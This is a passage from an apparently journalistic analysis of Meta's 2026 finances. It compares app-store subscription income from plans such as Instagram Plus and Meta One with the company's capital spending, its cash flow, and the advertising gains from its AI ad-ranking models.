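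That would leave fewer than 2 million of Meta's 15 million for WhatsApp Plus, every bundle and all free trials, which seems too few. Assuming a single price is also unrealistic, because it counts a creator paying $14.99 for a badge as almost four Instagram Plus subscribers. If a third of Instagram's subscription income came from plans at $14.99, Instagram would have about 6.9 million subscribers instead of 9.1 million.

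Lower prices abroad, however, would mean more subscribers for the same income. According to Rojas, Appfigures estimated that Americans accounted for 32% of Instagram's income and 39% of Facebook's. If Americans paid $3.99 for Instagram Plus and everyone else paid an average of $2, the plan would have about 15 million subscribers, which is Meta's total for all its subscriptions. Most likely some of the income came from more expensive plans, or payments were unusually high that week.

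The American shares of revenue were about 10% above their usual level, and Rojas concluded from this that Americans were subscribing at a disproportionately high rate. They may be, but revenue alone can't establish it, because an American pays as much for Instagram Plus as about four Indians do. Americans would account for a large share of revenue even if people in both countries were equally likely to subscribe.

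### Compared with Meta's spending

The full $630 million is a generous estimate of what Instagram and Facebook take in each year from all in-app purchases. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, and at that pace the company takes in $630 million in about 21 hours.

| Item | Amount a year | Multiple of the app-store estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook in-app purchases, at the September rate | $0.63bn | 1 |
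| Other revenue, at the third-quarter rate | $4.4bn | 7 |
| Expected 2026 loss on Reality Labs, which makes headsets and glasses | $18–19bn | About 29 |
| Expected 2026 capital expenditure | $135–145bn | About 220 |
| Total revenue, at the third-quarter rate | $258bn | About 410 |

In-app purchases at the September rate would equal about 0.25% of Meta's revenue and cover a little over a day and a half of its capital expenditure. Meta expects the Reality Labs loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027, a saving of $3 billion to $4 billion, or roughly five or six times the value of the purchases.

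Meta's capital expenditure has roughly doubled in a year, from $72.2 billion in 2025. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported that Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter and raised the lower end of its full-year forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion.

The spending has used up Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reported that operations brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, $2.1 billion less than Meta spent on equipment and buildings. A year earlier, free cash flow was $10.6 billion. At the September rate, all of Instagram's and Facebook's in-app purchases would total about $158 million a quarter, or 7% of the shortfall.

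Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge in the quarter for a settlement with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health. Operating profit fell from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion, but without the charge it would have risen to $22.9 billion. The charge probably had much less effect on cash, because Meta will pay the states over a decade (Gerut 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, which is more than enough to explain the fall in free cash flow.

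Meta is not about to run out of money. At the end of September it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities it could sell, against $83.7 billion of debt. It also plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

Comparing one year's subscriptions with one year's capital expenditure is a little unfair, because a data centre lasts for years. If everything Meta buys in 2026 lasted an average of six years (an invented figure), it would cost about $23 billion a year, which is still 37 times the app-store estimate. Much of the equipment also serves the feeds and adverts, and subscriptions only need to cover the cost of serving subscribers.

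### Why the subscriptions could still matter

An Instagram Plus subscriber pays $3.99 a month, or $47.88 a year. Meta's average revenue per person in 2025 was about $57, and subscribers still see adverts, so a subscription raises Meta's revenue from an average user by 84% before store fees. The extras cost almost nothing to provide, so most of what is left after those fees is profit.

The income is also more predictable than advertising. A clothing shop can cut its Instagram budget on the day its sales fall, but a subscriber keeps paying every month until they remember to cancel. According to Reuters, one purpose of Meta One is to diversify beyond adverts. Meta has reasons to do so. The dispute over consent in Europe threatens its advertising revenue there, and in October a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which Meta plans to appeal.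 But an extra quarter of a percent of revenue wouldn't protect it much from either.

The AI plans have a more modest purpose, which is to stop heavy users from costing Meta money. Suppose a short AI video costs 10 cents to make (another invented figure) and one person makes 100 a month. Meta spends $10 and gets back perhaps $5 from adverts. If that person takes Premium at $19.99, Meta keeps about $14 after a 30% store fee, enough to cover the videos. The plans could succeed at this with relatively few subscribers.

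Core may not cover its costs as easily, since some Plus subscribers can upgrade to it for a cent. Meta would lose money on those upgrades if the subscribers used even a little of the larger AI allowance. Meta can limit the loss by keeping the allowance small, which may be another reason it doesn't publish the allowance's size.

Some analysts expect far more. According to Rojas, the bank BNP Paribas forecasts that subscriptions will add $13.5 billion in revenue by 2028, and the bank Truist estimates $20 billion by 2030. The table shows how many subscribers Meta would need to reach these figures, assuming they are annual.

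| Forecast | Subscribers needed at $3.99 a month | Share of 3.64 billion daily users | Subscribers needed at $7.99 a month | Share of daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13.5bn (BNP Paribas, 2028) | 282 million | 7.7% | 141 million | 3.9% |
| $20bn (Truist, 2030) | 418 million | 11.5% | 209 million | 5.7% |

To meet BNP Paribas' forecast at $3.99, Meta would have to sign up more than twice the share of users that Snapchat+ had reached by 2025, and in less time. At $7.99, it would need only slightly more than Snapchat+'s share, but at twice the price, and Meta has many more users in countries where it has to charge less. A few million businesses on the expensive plans would bring Meta much closer to the forecast, because one Max subscription brings in as much revenue as 125 Instagram Plus subscriptions.

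To reach $13.5 billion from the September rate, Meta's subscription income would have to more than quadruple in each of the next two years. Truist's forecast is easier to believe because it requires income to multiply by about 2.4 each year for four years. The app-store estimate excludes WhatsApp and web sales, so the true starting point may be higher. Even so, both forecasts depend on many people paying for a social app for the first time.

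### How AI earns money through adverts

Advertising, which doesn't depend on persuading users to pay, brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, $13 billion more than a year earlier. That increase in a single quarter is almost as much as BNP Paribas expects subscriptions to add by 2028. Other revenue grew faster, by 59% compared with 26% for advertising, but advertising added about 32 times as many dollars.

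Meta uses AI to predict who will respond to an advert. On the first-quarter earnings call, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, credited improvements to two advertising models, Lattice and GEM, with raising the conversion rate of one type of advert by more than 6%. The conversion rate is the share of people who do what the advertiser wants, in this case open its website. A furniture shop that used to get 100 visits from an advert would now get about 106 from the same number of showings, and could afford to pay Meta a little more.

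Li also said that wider use of another model, which ranks adverts, had raised conversion rates by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram, according to MarketBeat. If advertising revenue rose by the same percentage, Meta would earn about $4 billion more a year at the third-quarter rate, more than six times the app-store estimate. The real gain is probably smaller, because the model doesn't affect every advert and advertisers keep part of the benefit. But a 0.25% increase in advertising revenue would match everything Instagram and Facebook take from in-app purchases.

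Meta's results are consistent with this account. In the third quarter it showed 10% more adverts and charged an average of 14% more for each. The number of daily users grew by 3%, so each person saw about 7% more adverts, either because they spent longer in the apps or because Meta spaced the adverts more closely. Better AI could help raise both the price and the time spent, but so could a strong economy, and Meta hasn't published figures that separate the effects.

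Fast growth in advertising doesn't prove that all the spending is worthwhile, either. Leaving out the settlement, Meta's costs rose by 36% in a year while its revenue rose by 26%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to about 35%. Mark Zuckerberg said in the October results that the investments "are paying off". Shortly before those results, Melissa Otto, a research head at S&P Global quoted by Gerut, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would lead to returns.

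The models that choose adverts are also different from the ones that Meta One subscribers pay to use. Better ad ranking is a good reason to buy computers for that work, but it doesn't justify the cost of training Muse Wonder, the more powerful language model Meta released in October. Muse can bring in advertising money indirectly, because Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to help choose their adverts. Meta hasn't disclosed how much those conversations are worth.
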